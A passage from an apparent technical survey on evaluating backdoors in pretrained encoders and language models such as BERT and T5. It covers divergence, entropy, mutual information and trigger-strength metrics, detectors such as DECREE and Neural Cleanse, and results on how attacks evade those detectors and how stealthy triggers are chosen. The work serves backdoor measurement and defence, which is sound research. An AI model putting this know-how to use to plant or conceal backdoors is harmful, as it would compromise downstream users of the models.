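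Models with similar divergences can differ greatly in how concentrated their triggered predictions are. With "Bolshevik" as the trigger, the model with "world" planted put 100% of triggered texts in one class and had a divergence of 1.5893. The model with "negative" planted put 60.93% in its top class, but its divergence was almost the same, 1.5539, because it rarely predicted that class without the trigger. A less concentrated model can even have a higher divergence. Zhang and colleagues planted a backdoor in an image model with CIFAR-10 and added a classification head for house numbers (SVHN). Only 42.88% of triggered images received the most common label, 9, but the divergence was 1.0536, higher than for the BERT model that put 80.84% of triggered texts in Album. Label 9 made up 4.21% of predictions on clean images and alone contributes 0.995 nats to the divergence.

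Since the DBPedia test set has classes of equal size, an accurate classifier would predict each label for about 7.1% of clean texts, and a complete collapse onto any one label would score about 2.64. The BERT scores vary so much because the classifiers' clean predictions are far from even.

Scores can also be too high for the same reason. One T5 model scored 4.6922 on a task with three kinds of cancer documents, where going from evenly split predictions to a single label would score 1.10. The divergence can't exceed −ln of the smallest share of clean predictions that any class receives, so this classifier must have given one of the three labels to fewer than 1% of the clean documents. About a third of the documents belong to each class, so the classifier was already bad at the task without the trigger, and much of the score comes from that.

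If triggered inputs are assigned to a class that the classifier never predicts for clean inputs, the formula divides by zero and the divergence is infinite. This could easily happen, since the BERT model with "Bolshevik" and "world" labeled no clean text Written Work, although 1,000 of the 14,000 texts describe written works. A common fix is to add one to every count before computing the shares, but the score then depends on the size of the test set. If every triggered text were assigned to a DBPedia class that is never predicted for clean texts, the score would be about 9.5 with 14,000 texts and about 7.1 with 1,400.

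The order of the two distributions also matters. Zhang and colleagues put the triggered distribution first, as in the formula above. Swapping them would make the divergence infinite whenever the trigger stopped the classifier from predicting a class it otherwise predicts, as happens in every complete collapse.

### What the largest share and entropy miss

The largest predicted share is easier to interpret, but it also needs a reference point. In a two-class task it can't fall below 50%, so a share of 60% might mean very little, while on DBPedia 60% would be more than eight times an even share. Printing the clean share of the same class next to it, as in the BERT results above, solves most of the problem.

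A more serious weakness is that neither the largest share nor the entropy detects a switch from one favoured label to another. On the gender task, for example, the random-wrong-topic backdoor's trigger changed the three labels' shares from 45.9%, 38.6% and 15.5% to 27.2%, 25.3% and 47.5%. The third label gained 32 points, but the largest share rose by only 1.6 points and the entropy rose slightly, from 1.01 to 1.06 nats. The KL divergence, 0.2827, does reflect the change, which is the main reason to report it despite its awkward scale.

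All three measures fail when an attack spreads its errors evenly across classes. *CUBA* (Wu and Zhang, 2025) describes a backdoor that spreads triggered images evenly over all the wrong classes. If the test set has equal classes and the attack works perfectly, every prediction is wrong, but each label still receives an equal share. The largest share and entropy then show no concentration, and the KL divergence is zero if the clean predictions were also even. Only the fall in accuracy would reveal the attack. The measures can also miss a backdoor that sends each class to a different wrong label, for the same reason.

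One remedy is to compute entropy separately for each true class. Li, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Untargeted Backdoor Watermark*, did this because they wanted to mark datasets with a backdoor that nobody could use to force a particular prediction. Their measure of dispersion is the average

Σⱼ (nⱼ / N) × H(p⁽ʲ⁾)

where nⱼ is the number of inputs with true class j and p⁽ʲ⁾ is the distribution of their predicted labels. The higher it is, the harder it is for an attacker to control the result.

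In the truck example, predictions with the trigger have an entropy of 0.87 nats for each animal class and zero for the truck class, an average of 0.65. Without the trigger, the average is about 0.43 if each class's ten errors are spread evenly over the other labels. The trigger therefore makes predictions more varied within the true classes, although it makes them less varied overall. The within-class average is high because the backdoor works on only 70% of the animals. If it worked on all of them, the within-class average and the overall entropy would both be zero. For a four-class version of Wu and Zhang's attack, the within-class average would be ln 3, or 1.10 nats, which distinguishes it from an accurate classifier even though the overall label shares are the same. Calculating the within-class average requires the true labels.

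### Comparing with the clean control

As with accuracy and ASR, the tester needs to compute these measures for the clean control too, with and without the trigger.

In the truck example, the control labels 30 of the 300 triggered animals "truck". If it also recognises 85 of the 100 triggered trucks and spreads its remaining predictions evenly across the other classes, its largest share is 28.75%. If its clean predictions are also evenly spread across all the classes, its KL divergence is 0.004 nats. The backdoored classifier's values are much higher, at 77.5% and 0.61 nats.

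Zhang and colleagues don't report how a clean model responds to the trigger. They compare the backdoored model's predictions with and without the trigger, so the divergence combines the backdoor's effect with the word's ordinary effect. The ordinary effect could be substantial. The trigger replaces the first word of a text, which in a short description may well be the name of the thing described, and "Trump" in that position might push even a clean classifier towards Office Holder.

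In the paper's DBPedia results, the ordinary meaning of "Trump" probably doesn't explain most of the concentration. In BERT, the same word led to Album, Animal, Company, Athlete or Office Holder, depending on the planted label. Nearly all texts went to Animal in one model and most went to Album in another, a difference that the word's ordinary meaning can't explain.

On the gender task, however, both planted sentiments led to "female". The backdoor may cause this, but a clean model could also lean towards that label when the first word is missing. On CoLA, some sentences probably become unacceptable when a stray name replaces their first word. That could explain part of the shift to "unacceptable" in one model, but not the shift to "acceptable" in the other.

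The image result is also hard to judge without a control. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the largest share of triggered images assigned to one digit was 42.88%, for the digit 9. Jia and colleagues' clean encoders assigned up to 46% of triggered images to a single digit on the same house-number dataset, so a share of 42.88% doesn't establish a backdoor effect. An effect remains plausible because 9 was rare among the clean predictions in Zhang and colleagues' test, whereas the digit in Jia and colleagues' result was the most common one.

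### When the attacker suppresses the concentration

Zhang and colleagues also trained backdoored models on several tasks at once to reduce the trigger's effect outside the planted task. They then measured the KL divergence on ten tasks not used in this training. With the four language models, two planted sentiments and one trigger ("Trump"), this gives 80 comparisons.

| Planted task | Comparisons | Below 0.1 nats before | Below 0.1 nats after |
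|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 80 | 16 | 72 |
| News topic | 160 | 11 | 116 |

The reduction was less reliable for backdoors planted with news topics. Six of those 160 scores went up. The highest score after the extra training was 1.1621, down from 1.7180, for a T5 classifier that classifies tweets by whether they are about real disasters.

A score below 0.1 can also reflect a substantial shift in predictions. In a two-class task with even clean predictions, a divergence of 0.1 means one label's share has risen from 50% to about 72%. Many of the reduced scores are much lower, though. On fake-news detection, the score for the BERT model with "negative" planted fell from 0.6902 to 0.0004, which corresponds to a shift of less than two percentage points from an even split.

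The extra training barely weakened the backdoor on its own task. With "Trump" and a planted sentiment, the attack success rate stayed above 99.5% in all four models. So a tester who finds no concentration on an unrelated task can't conclude that the encoder has no backdoor.

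## What the pattern of errors says about the trigger

The measures of concentration pool triggered inputs from all true classes. A tester who has the true labels can keep a separate count for each class, as in the rows of the error table for the truck example. The rows help distinguish three effects a trigger can have.

In an all-to-one backdoor, the trigger moves the features of every input to roughly the same point, so the large numbers in all the rows are in the same column. If the trigger only damages the features, they no longer identify the class, and the errors in each row scatter over several columns. In an all-to-all backdoor, the trigger moves each class into the region of a different class, so each row has one large number, and no two of these are in the same column.

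### When every class moves to the next

Suppose the trigger makes the four-class classifier label every cat "dog", every dog "horse", every horse "truck" and every truck "cat".

| True class | Predicted cat with trigger | Predicted dog with trigger | Predicted horse with trigger | Predicted truck with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Horse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
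| Truck | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All images | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With the trigger, every prediction is wrong, but the classifier still predicts each label 100 times, as it does without the trigger. So pⱼ and qⱼ are both 0.25 for every label, and each term of the KL divergence is 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.25) = 0. The largest predicted share stays at 25% and the entropy at ln 4, so none of the three measures shows the trigger's effect.

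### Mutual information

Mutual information does use the rows. It measures how much uncertainty about the true class disappears once we know the prediction. Let rᵢⱼ be the share of all triggered inputs that belong to class i and receive label j, and let sᵢ be the share that belong to class i. Then

I = Σᵢⱼ rᵢⱼ ln(rᵢⱼ / (sᵢ pⱼ))

The result is zero if the predictions don't depend on the true class at all. The same quantity is the entropy of all the predictions minus the average entropy within the true classes:

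I = H(p) − Σᵢ sᵢ H(p⁽ⁱ⁾)

If all inputs from each class receive the same predicted label, the second term is zero and the mutual information equals the overall entropy. The mutual information is lower only when inputs from the same class receive different labels.

The table below applies the formula to a perfect classifier with four equal classes. "Pure damage" means that the classifier picks labels evenly at random, whatever the image shows. These values follow from the definitions, not from a published test.

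| Effect of the trigger | Accuracy (%) | Entropy (nats) | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| All-to-one | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| All-to-all | 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Cats and dogs to "truck", horses and trucks to "cat" | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Pure damage | 25 | 1.39 | 0 |
| Random wrong label | 0 | 1.39 | 0.29 |

An all-to-all backdoor and a trigger with no effect both give an entropy of ln 4 and a mutual information of ln 4. The backdoor swaps the labels, which loses no information because anyone who knows the swap can undo it. Accuracy distinguishes the two cases, so a tester needs all three measures.

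Real classifiers fall between these ideal cases. In the original truck example, mutual information is about 0.95 nats without the trigger, assuming each class's errors are spread evenly over the other labels. With the trigger, it falls to 0.13 nats. The trigger removes most of the information about the class, as an all-to-one backdoor should, but some remains because the backdoor fails on 30% of the animals.

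Mutual information is a poor scale for the strength of an all-to-all backdoor, however. If the trigger moves half of each class to the next label and leaves the other half alone, the value falls from 1.39 to 0.69 nats. If it moves everything, the value climbs back to 1.39. A tester who knows the attacker's plan can use a version of ASR instead. Write G(y) for the label that the attacker wants for class y. Then

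ASR = #{i : f(xᵢ + δ) = G(yᵢ)} / N

Small test sets also inflate estimates of mutual information. When the true value is zero, the expected estimate is about (C − 1)²/(2N) nats for N images in C classes, which is 0.01 for 400 images in four classes and 0.20 for 200 images in ten.

### Backdoors that depend on the true class

In 2017, Gu and colleagues trained a network to classify each handwritten digit as the next one up when a trigger appeared in the corner of the image. Its predictions differed from the attacker's labels on 0.56% of triggered images, while an ordinary network misclassified 0.50% of clean ones. With so few exceptions, the mutual information between the true digit and the prediction on triggered images must be at least about 2.25 nats, out of a maximum of 2.30 for ten equally common classes. Yet the network's accuracy on those images can't have been more than 0.56%.

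Those two error rates are close because the network has to recognise a 3 before it can turn it into a 4. The classifier's ordinary mistakes therefore lower the ASR of an all-to-all backdoor, but they need not affect an all-to-one backdoor, which sends every image to the same label. If the truck classifier shifted each of its usual predictions to the next label, its all-to-all ASR would be 90%, because it recognises only 90% of the images. A tester who compared that with an all-to-one ASR of 99% might wrongly conclude that the trigger affected the features less.

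In the random-label attack on American traffic signs, described earlier, the classifier's errors on triggered signs still depended on the true class. The classifier had three classes, so guessing would have given an accuracy of about a third if the classes were equally common, but its accuracy on triggered signs was 1.3%. A network can be wrong that consistently only if it still distinguishes the signs and gives a label other than the correct one. If it were always wrong, with equally common classes and errors split evenly between the two wrong labels, the mutual information between true and predicted labels would be ln 3 − ln 2, or 0.41 nats.

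After transfer to Swedish signs, the same backdoor left accuracy at 61.6%, so the new classifier no longer avoided the right answer. All five classes lost more accuracy than in the clean control. This is evidence against the trigger sending everything to one Swedish class, because signs of that class should then have kept their label or even gained accuracy, as the trucks do in the truck example. The errors could still be scattered, or each class could have its own destination.

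In more recent work covering the range between one target and many, *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) divided the source classes into groups and gave each group its own target class, with the same trigger throughout. The attacks poisoned the classifier's training data, so the results don't measure transfer. The table below shows the success rates of the existing form of the attack on CIFAR-10. Its last column shows the success rates that remained after Neural Cleanse, a defence that looks for a single label that a small trigger can make the model assign to inputs from all other classes.

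| Target classes | ASR (%) | ASR after Neural Cleanse (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.4 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 89.2 | 90.3 |
| 5 | 87.6 | 86.0 |
| 10 | 86.7 | 86.4 |

Most of the drop in ASR comes with the second target class, when the network's output first has to depend on the content of the image. Going from two targets to ten lowers ASR by only another 2.5 points. The gap between one target and ten is much wider when the attacker has little poisoned data. With triggers on 0.2% of the training images, ASR was 87.8% for one target and 43.8% for ten.

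The last column shows how much Neural Cleanse depends on the assumption that a backdoor sends all triggered inputs to the same class. It nearly eliminated the backdoor with one target class and barely affected the others.

Wang and colleagues argue that errors spread over several classes are harder to detect because they look more like a model's natural mistakes. This is true of the column totals of the confusion matrix but much less true of its rows. A classifier's natural mistakes usually involve similar classes and affect a small part of each row, while this attack moves most of a row to one label. Their improved version makes the rows look even stranger by pairing each group with a distant target, such as cats and dogs with "truck", because such pairs are easier for the network to learn.

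### Spillover to other source classes

An attacker may want the trigger to work on only one source class. If it does, only that class's row in the error table should change. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, found that such backdoors often affect other rows too.

They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on data in which some automobiles carried a faint trigger and the label "truck". The trigger was four altered pixels for 25 classifiers and a faint pattern over the whole image for another 25. The average ASR on triggered automobiles was 97.8% with the four-pixel trigger and 97.4% with the whole-image pattern. They then added each classifier's trigger to test images of the eight classes that were neither automobile nor truck. Many of the classifiers also labeled large shares of these images as trucks, although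 they had not been trained to do so.

Xiang and colleagues call this "collateral damage". They explain that some classes share features with automobiles, and the network doesn't learn to restrict the trigger's effect to automobiles. They add that it isn't easy to tell such a backdoor from one planted for several source classes.

When they tried to recover the attacker's source and target classes, they identified the target more reliably than the source. For every ordered pair of classes, they searched for a small change that would make the classifier assign most images of the first class to the second, and took an unusually small change as evidence of a backdoor. With the whole-image trigger, they identified both classes correctly in 23 of the 25 classifiers and only the target in the other two. Whenever they identified the wrong source, the classifier still labeled more than 88.4% of that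 class's triggered images as "truck".

The confusion matrix column where errors gather is good evidence of the backdoor's target class, but the rows that contribute to it are weaker evidence of which classes the attacker meant to affect. If a trigger moves 95% of the cats, 60% of the dogs and 5% of the horses to "truck", the attacker may have targeted cats alone or both cats and dogs. Either way, the user's classifier is vulnerable on both. This uncertainty probably grows after transfer, since the new task may not contain the original source class, and only similar classes would respond to the trigger.

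### Other reasons for a shared destination

If triggered inputs all receive the same label, that suggests their features have collapsed to one point. Some of the repurposed language models showed this pattern, assigning nearly every triggered text to one class. But scattered features can also receive the same label if they all lie in the region the classifier head assigns to that class.

One possibility is an absorbing class, a label that a classifier gives to many unusual inputs. Jia and colleagues may have seen this with a clean CLIP classifier that labelled more than half of the triggered house numbers "0".

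A clean control can expose an absorbing class, but the backdoored encoder may have one that the control lacks. The tester can check for this by adding patches the same size as the trigger, with colours or patterns the attacker is unlikely to have used. If these also send images to the same label, the classifier is reacting to patches in general.

Using several triggers with different targets is an even better check. Jia and colleagues planted three in one encoder: a white square at the bottom right for "airplane", a green one at the top left for "truck" and a purple one in the centre for "horse". In the resulting STL-10 classifier, the three success rates were 99.73%, 100.00% and 99.86%. An absorbing class can't explain these results, because it would have collected the triggered images whichever of the three triggers they carried.

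The reverse result is less informative. When several triggers lead to the same label, as NeuBA's did in some models with batch normalization, the error tables would be identical whether the triggers all produce the same features or produce different features that the classifier happens to give the same label.

Imbalanced training data can also make a trigger that only damages features look like an all-to-one backdoor, because a head trained on many more examples of one class may choose that class whenever the features are unclear. If the encoder is frozen, the tester can train another head on equal numbers of images from each class. The new head's predictions should spread across more classes if the features are damaged, but will still share one label, possibly a different one, if the features have collapsed.

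Class imbalance also lowers the maximum mutual information, which can't exceed the entropy of the true labels. On a test set of 900 healthy and 100 tumor images, even a perfect classifier reaches only 0.33 nats. A small value with the trigger is evidence of lost information only if the value without it is much higher.

Some pairs of classes are also easy to confuse without any backdoor. If a classifier already labels many cats "dog", a weak disturbance may make it mislabel most of the rest the same way. In their search, Xiang and colleagues estimate how large a change would have produced the existing confusion and add it to the change they found, so that naturally similar classes don't look suspicious. When reading an error table, the tester can make a simpler correction by comparing each row with the same row for the clean control.

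### Checking the features directly

Researchers can answer some of these questions from the encoder's features, without a classification head. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two feature vectors. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

Jia and colleagues compared the features of each triggered test image with those of the reference image that their backdoor was meant to imitate. The features were much more similar with the backdoored encoder than with the clean one, and they attribute the high ASR to this similarity. When ASR is low, a high similarity would indicate that the trigger still works but the head gives the reference image a label other than the target. The head did misclassify two of the three truck photographs described earlier, and ASR was low with both.

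A tester without a reference image can compare the triggered images with one another. In *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (2023), Feng, Tao and colleagues did this with 1,024 random CIFAR-10 images and reported the average pairwise cosine similarity.

| Encoder | Without trigger | With trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.2193 | 0.2922 |
| Backdoored | 0.2442 | 0.9904 |

In the clean encoder, the trigger makes the images slightly more alike, as expected, since they all now contain the same patch. In the backdoored encoder, triggered images have a cosine similarity of 0.99, which is an angle of about 8 degrees, compared with about 73 degrees in the clean encoder. This is direct evidence of collapse. An absorbing class or an unbalanced head could not produce it, because the similarity is measured without a head.

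Feng and colleagues turned this observation into a detector called DECREE, which doesn't require the tester to know the trigger. It searches for the smallest patch that gives a batch of different images an average similarity above 0.99. The smaller this patch is, the more likely the encoder has a backdoor. They define the score as

PL1 = ‖m‖₁ / ‖x‖₁

where ‖m‖₁ is the size of the reconstructed trigger, found by adding up its values, and ‖x‖₁ is the largest size that any input to the encoder could have. The division makes scores comparable between encoders that take images of different dimensions. DECREE treats an encoder as backdoored if the score is below 0.1.

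In the main test by Feng and colleagues, DECREE detected 330 of 333 backdoored encoders and wrongly flagged 2 of 111 clean ones. The three misses were all attacks on CLIP that used sentences about the digit one as the target. Feng and colleagues explain that such a target consists of several sentences, so the features of triggered images don't cluster as tightly around one point. If those features all lay in the same class region, a downstream classifier would still give the images one label, and the error table wouldn't show how spread out the features were.

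An experiment with two older detectors shows why a score for the encoder is useful. The backdoor targeted a picture of the digit 1, and the testers built three downstream classifiers on the same encoder. Neural Cleanse, which treats a score above 2 as suspicious, gave 2.18 for the house-number classifier, but 1.23 for STL-10 and 1.49 for traffic signs, which lack the target class. The other detector, ABS, also found the backdoor only in the house-number classifier. Detection may not be reliable even there, since Jia and colleagues had measured a Neural Cleanse score of 1.34 for a house-number classifier with a similar backdoor.

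But similarity between triggered images has the same weakness as concentration. If every cat takes on the features of a dog and every dog those of a horse, the average similarity over all pairs would barely change, and DECREE's search would have no common point to find. Feng and colleagues limit their claims to backdoors that affect all classes except the target and use a fixed trigger. To detect an all-to-all backdoor, a tester could compare each triggered image's features with the average clean features of every class and see which is closest.

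An attacker can also deliberately evade the threshold. Feng and colleagues trained one backdoor to make the features of triggered images less alike, and its score rose to 0.14, so DECREE missed it. However, its ASR on a downstream task fell from 99.9% to 69.9%. A backdoor needs many different images to receive one label, so if it spreads their features too far apart, the classifier gives some of them other labels.

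### What the errors can't reveal about the trigger

The error table shows which classes the classifier assigns to triggered inputs, which depends on the features the trigger produces and on the classifier's head. Triggers that look very different can cause the same misclassification. Gu and colleagues trained three networks to label stop signs as speed-limit signs, each with a different trigger: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower. The success rates were 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7%, respectively. A reader could not tell from these results alone which trigger each network had learned.

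The trigger's position is just as hard to infer. In *SoK*, Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) placed square triggers in the four corners and the centre of images. They poisoned the data for the new task and, in most tests, froze most layers of a clean pretrained model. With their largest trigger, 8% of the image's width and height, position made no noticeable difference to ASR on MNIST or CIFAR-10.

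On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, triggers in the centre worked well, while those in the corners mostly had an ASR near zero. But colour and size also affected the result, since a large green square in a corner had an ASR of up to 40%. A tester therefore couldn't infer the trigger's position from the score, because several combinations of position, colour and size could produce a middling score.

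Reconstructing a trigger gives more information than counting errors, but the reconstructed trigger may not match the attacker's. Xiang and colleagues found that when the attacker's pattern was relatively strong, a much weaker pattern could still make the classifier assign most source-class inputs to the target class.

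## Success as a function of trigger strength

An ASR measures a backdoor's success at a single trigger strength, and the choice of strength can determine the result. For images, strength can mean the size of a patch or the intensity of a pattern spread over the whole picture. For text, it usually means the number of times the trigger appears.

Shen and colleagues explain that one trigger word often has no effect on a long text, so the ASR there might be 0%, while a large number of insertions can produce 100% on short texts. The trigger is one of only a few words influencing the feature vector in a one-line film review but one of hundreds in a long review, so the same backdoor can appear ineffective on one dataset and fully effective on another.

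### Counting insertions

To replace ASR at a fixed number of insertions, they propose three measures. The first, effectiveness (E), is the smallest number of insertions that makes the classifier give a text the trigger's label, meaning the label it gives to the trigger alone. With F for the classifier, α for the trigger and x for a text that doesn't already have that label,

E = min{t : F(x with t copies of α) = F(α)}

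Each copy goes between two randomly chosen words. The second measure, stealthiness (S), is the share of the text that the triggers take up, with lengths l counted in characters:

S = E × l(α) / l(x)

The third, capability (C), combines the two:

C = 1 / (E × S) = l(x) / (E² × l(α))

Despite their names, low values of E and S are good for the attacker, as is a high value of C.

Shen and colleagues used the 12-letter word "heterogenous" as one of their triggers. On Amazon product reviews, its average E was 3.12 and its average S was 0.110. About three copies total 37 characters, or 11% of a 340-character text. These averages give a C of 1/(3.12 × 0.110), or 2.9. Shen and colleagues recommend triggers with a C above 10. A trigger meets this threshold if one copy is enough and makes up less than a tenth of the text.

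For nine triggers of this kind, they report an average E of 2.40 on Amazon and 1.88 on Twitter. (The nine published Amazon values average 2.43.) The average S is higher on Twitter, at 17.3% compared with 7.5% on Amazon, because tweets are so short that even fewer copies take up a larger share of the text.

E is a better measure than C of how well a backdoor transfers, because C also depends on the length of the text. The trigger "Les Misérables" needed only one insertion in every test text on both datasets, yet its C was 20.0 on Amazon and 6.8 on Twitter. An attacker can still use C to choose a trigger that a reader might overlook.

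### Text length and other causes

Shen and colleagues also measured E for RIPPLES, the attack by Kurita and colleagues, on datasets with texts of different lengths. They used the same five triggers for both backdoors and prepared RIPPLES on SST-2 film reviews. The lengths below are apparently in words or word fragments.

| Dataset | Task | Average length | E, RIPPLES | E, Shen and colleagues' attack |
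|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Sentiment | 23 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Amazon | Sentiment | 99 | 2.35 | 1.30 |
| Yelp | Sentiment | 167 | 3.27 | 1.29 |
| IMDB | Sentiment | 299 | 4.03 | 1.53 |
| OffensEval | Abusive language | 38 | 1.95 | 1.00 |
| Twitter | Abusive language | 37 | 6.27 | 1.14 |

On the four sentiment tasks, the E of RIPPLES rises with text length. With one trigger inserted, its ASR would be about 100% on SST-2 and much lower on IMDB. Inserting triggers in proportion to length wouldn't make the tests equally hard either, because IMDB reviews are 13 times as long as SST-2 sentences but need only four times as many triggers.

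Text length can't explain why E is three times as high on Twitter as on the other abusive-language dataset, because the texts in both are almost equally long. Something about the task or the fine-tuning must have weakened the link between the trigger and its label on Twitter. E alone doesn't distinguish this weakening from dilution by a long text, so a tester should compare datasets of similar length.

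The position of the trigger matters too, so a published strength is incomplete without it. Shen and colleagues put the trigger at the start of the text to measure ASR and at random positions to measure E. This is why the NeuBA symbol mentioned earlier could have an ASR of 98.7% but an E of 4.38, when a trigger that works on nearly every text after one insertion should have an E close to 1. One of their own triggers had a better E, 2.63, but a worse ASR, 59.8%.

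### Texts that never change their label

Some texts may never get the trigger's label, however many insertions they contain. E, the smallest number of insertions that works, is then undefined. Shen and colleagues don't say what they do with such texts, or whether they stop after a maximum number of insertions.

Leaving out the texts whose labels the trigger never changes makes the attack look stronger than it is. Suppose E is the number of insertions needed to change a text's label, and the trigger changes 50 of 100 labels after one insertion and the other 50 after three. The average E is 2.0. If fine-tuning then weakens the backdoor so that the second group's labels never change, the average over the remaining 50 texts is 1.0, and the weaker backdoor gets the better score. If the tester instead stops at ten insertions and counts each failure as ten, the average is 5.5. With a limit of twenty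 it is 10.5, so the result depends mostly on the limit.

This uncertainty affects the highest published values of E. In a NeuBA model that Shen and colleagues reproduced, three triggers had an ASR of 0.8% and an average E between 8.15 and 9.86. Almost every text may have changed its label after eight to ten insertions. It is also possible that most texts never changed, in which case the averages could describe a few successes or reflect a limit on the search.

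A curve avoids the problem. Let A(t) be the share of eligible texts that get the trigger's label with t insertions. If a text that has changed its label keeps the new one when the tester adds more triggers, A(t) is also the share of texts whose E is at most t. The average of E is then the area above the curve:

average E = Σₜ (1 − A(t)), for t = 0, 1, 2, …

In the example before fine-tuning, A is 0%, 50%, 50% and 100% for zero to three insertions, and the sum is 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.0. After fine-tuning, A stays at 50% however many triggers the tester adds, so each further term adds 0.5 and the sum grows without limit. The curve shows that half the texts respond to one trigger and the rest don't respond at all. If there is room for only one number, the median E is safer than the average, provided that more than half the texts change their label within the limit.

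### Repeated insertion with NeuBA

Zhang and colleagues measured how NeuBA's ASR changes with the number of triggers by inserting one to five into each text. They used BERT and again averaged over five fine-tuning seeds. For three of the six labels the ASR was already above 99% with one trigger. The results for the other three are below, with the standard deviation over seeds for SST-2.

| Triggers | SST-2, positive: ASR (%) | SST-2, positive: standard deviation | OLID, toxic: ASR (%) | Enron, spam: ASR (%) |
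|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.05 | 13.69 | 91.92 | 92.48 |
| 2 | 96.50 | 7.00 | 94.42 | 93.70 |
| 3 | 97.27 | 5.46 | 95.17 | 94.12 |
| 4 | 97.38 | 5.24 | 95.58 | 94.14 |
| 5 | 97.49 | 5.02 | 96.42 | 93.95 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the influence of triggers can add up. On SST-2, adding more triggers raises the attack success rate for the positive label by 4.4 points and reduces its standard deviation from 13.69 to 5.02. Most of the improvement comes with the second trigger.

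The rise and the smaller spread probably both come from improvement in one of the five classifiers, as the other four had no room to improve. As noted earlier, the SST-2 figures for one trigger fit four seeds near 100% and one near 66%. The figures for more triggers fit the same pattern, with the weak seed at about 83% for two triggers and 87% for five. A tester who used only one trigger would have concluded that the weak seed's classifier had lost about a third of the backdoor's effect, but using five triggers apparently recovered more than half of that loss.

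The ASR on Enron peaks at four triggers and then drops by 0.19 points. The drop is tiny compared with the standard deviation of about 12 points, but more triggers don't guarantee a higher ASR.

### Patch size and intensity

Images have a fixed size, so testers strengthen the trigger by enlarging a patch instead of repeating a word. BadEncoder varies the side length of its white square on images of 32 × 32 pixels. It reports roughly the size at which the ASR becomes high, but does not define "high" as a number.

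| Pretraining data | Downstream task | Sufficient patch (pixels) | Share of image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 3 × 3 | 0.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 5 × 5 | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | 10 × 10 | 9.8 |
| STL-10 | GTSRB | 3 × 3 | 0.9 |

With a 5 × 5 patch on the CIFAR-10 encoder, the attack works on house numbers and general objects but not reliably on traffic signs. With the standard 10 × 10 patch, the ASR is above 98% on all three tasks. Traffic signs aren't inherently harder to attack, since a patch with a tenth of the area is enough when the encoder was pretrained on STL-10.

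Jia and colleagues apparently planted a new backdoor for each patch size, because they also compare accuracy on ordinary images across the sizes. Their curve shows how large a trigger the attacker needs to plant. A tester with one finished encoder would instead measure how that encoder responds when the test patch is smaller or larger than the planted one.

The trigger strength used to plant a backdoor can shift the second kind of curve substantially. Shen and colleagues prepared several language models, each with a different number of triggers per training text. After fine-tuning, the average E was 1.23 for the model prepared with one trigger per text and 10.09 for the model prepared with nine. A test that inserts one trigger would find the first backdoor and probably miss most of the second.

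Jin and colleagues' trigger covers the whole image, so its strength depends on its intensity. They add a pattern αδ to the image, where α lies between 0 and 1 and δ changes no pixel by more than 8 of the 255 brightness levels. At α = 0.5, no pixel changes by more than 4 levels. Their formulas for ASR and flip rate add δ without a scaling factor, so the Poison-then-Hide rates in earlier sections are for α = 1 and may not hold for a fainter pattern.

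A bound in the same paper helps to explain how intensity affects success. Jin and colleagues use it to show when a released model ignores the trigger, but the reasoning also applies to a downstream classifier. Let q(x) be the lead of the predicted class over the runner-up in the classifier's raw scores. If adding a pattern of length ‖δ‖ changes the vector of scores by at most L‖δ‖, the prediction can't change while

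√2 × L × α‖δ‖ < q(x)

Each image therefore has its own minimum intensity, which is higher for images that the classifier labels with a large lead. The ASR rises with α as the trigger passes the minimum for more images, just as A(t) rises when more texts reach their E. The bound only rules out changes below the minimum. Above it, the prediction may stay the same or change to a label other than the target.

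### Plotting the clean control on the same axes

The most informative way to report the effect of trigger strength is to plot it against the share of inputs from other classes that the classifier assigns to the target class. The plot should start at zero strength and show the clean control on the same axes. The invented results below extend the truck example, which has used a 4% patch as the trigger so far.

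| Patch, share of image (%) | Backdoored: animals labelled "truck" (%) | Control: animals labelled "truck" (%) | Difference (points) | Rescaled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 15 | 4 | 11 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 70 | 10 | 60 | 66.7 |
| 16 | 96 | 40 | 56 | 93.3 |
| 50 | 100 | 90 | 10 | 100 |

A tester who used only the largest patch would report an ASR of 100%, although 90% of the animals would be labeled "truck" even without a backdoor. The rescaled value is also 100% at that size, but it is based on only the 30 of 300 animals that the control doesn't label "truck". The evidence is much better at patch sizes of 4% and 16%, where the two curves are far apart.

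The control matters most at high strength because a strong trigger destroys much of the input. If a patch covers the whole image, all triggered images are identical, and any classifier must give them the same label, whether or not its encoder has a backdoor. The control's ASR is then 100% if that label happens to be the target class and 0% otherwise, but its largest predicted share is 100% either way. A weak trigger leaves most of the image visible, so a clean classifier usually keeps its prediction.

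Many copies of a word can overwhelm a text in the same way, especially if the word is relevant to the task. Shen and colleagues note that when an angry emoticon turns a positive prediction into a negative one, the backdoor may not be the cause. They also tested sentiment words as triggers, and "bad" needed an average of 14.8 insertions on Amazon reviews. If those insertions produced the label "negative", a clean classifier might well have changed its prediction after fifteen copies too. Measuring E on a clean control would show whether this is so, but they report it only for backdoored models. The NeuBA results for one to five triggers have no clean control either. SST-2 sentences are short, so five extra symbols could explain some of the weak seed's improvement.

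The two curves also help distinguish a weakened backdoor from a missing one. If the backdoored curve follows the control at every strength, the test has found no effect of the backdoor. If it rises at a higher trigger strength than it did before transfer but still reaches nearly 100% while the control stays low, the backdoor is intact and needs a stronger trigger. If it levels off at 60%, some inputs don't respond at any tested strength.

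### Visibility

Papers on image backdoors often report how similar an image with the trigger is to the original. One common score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

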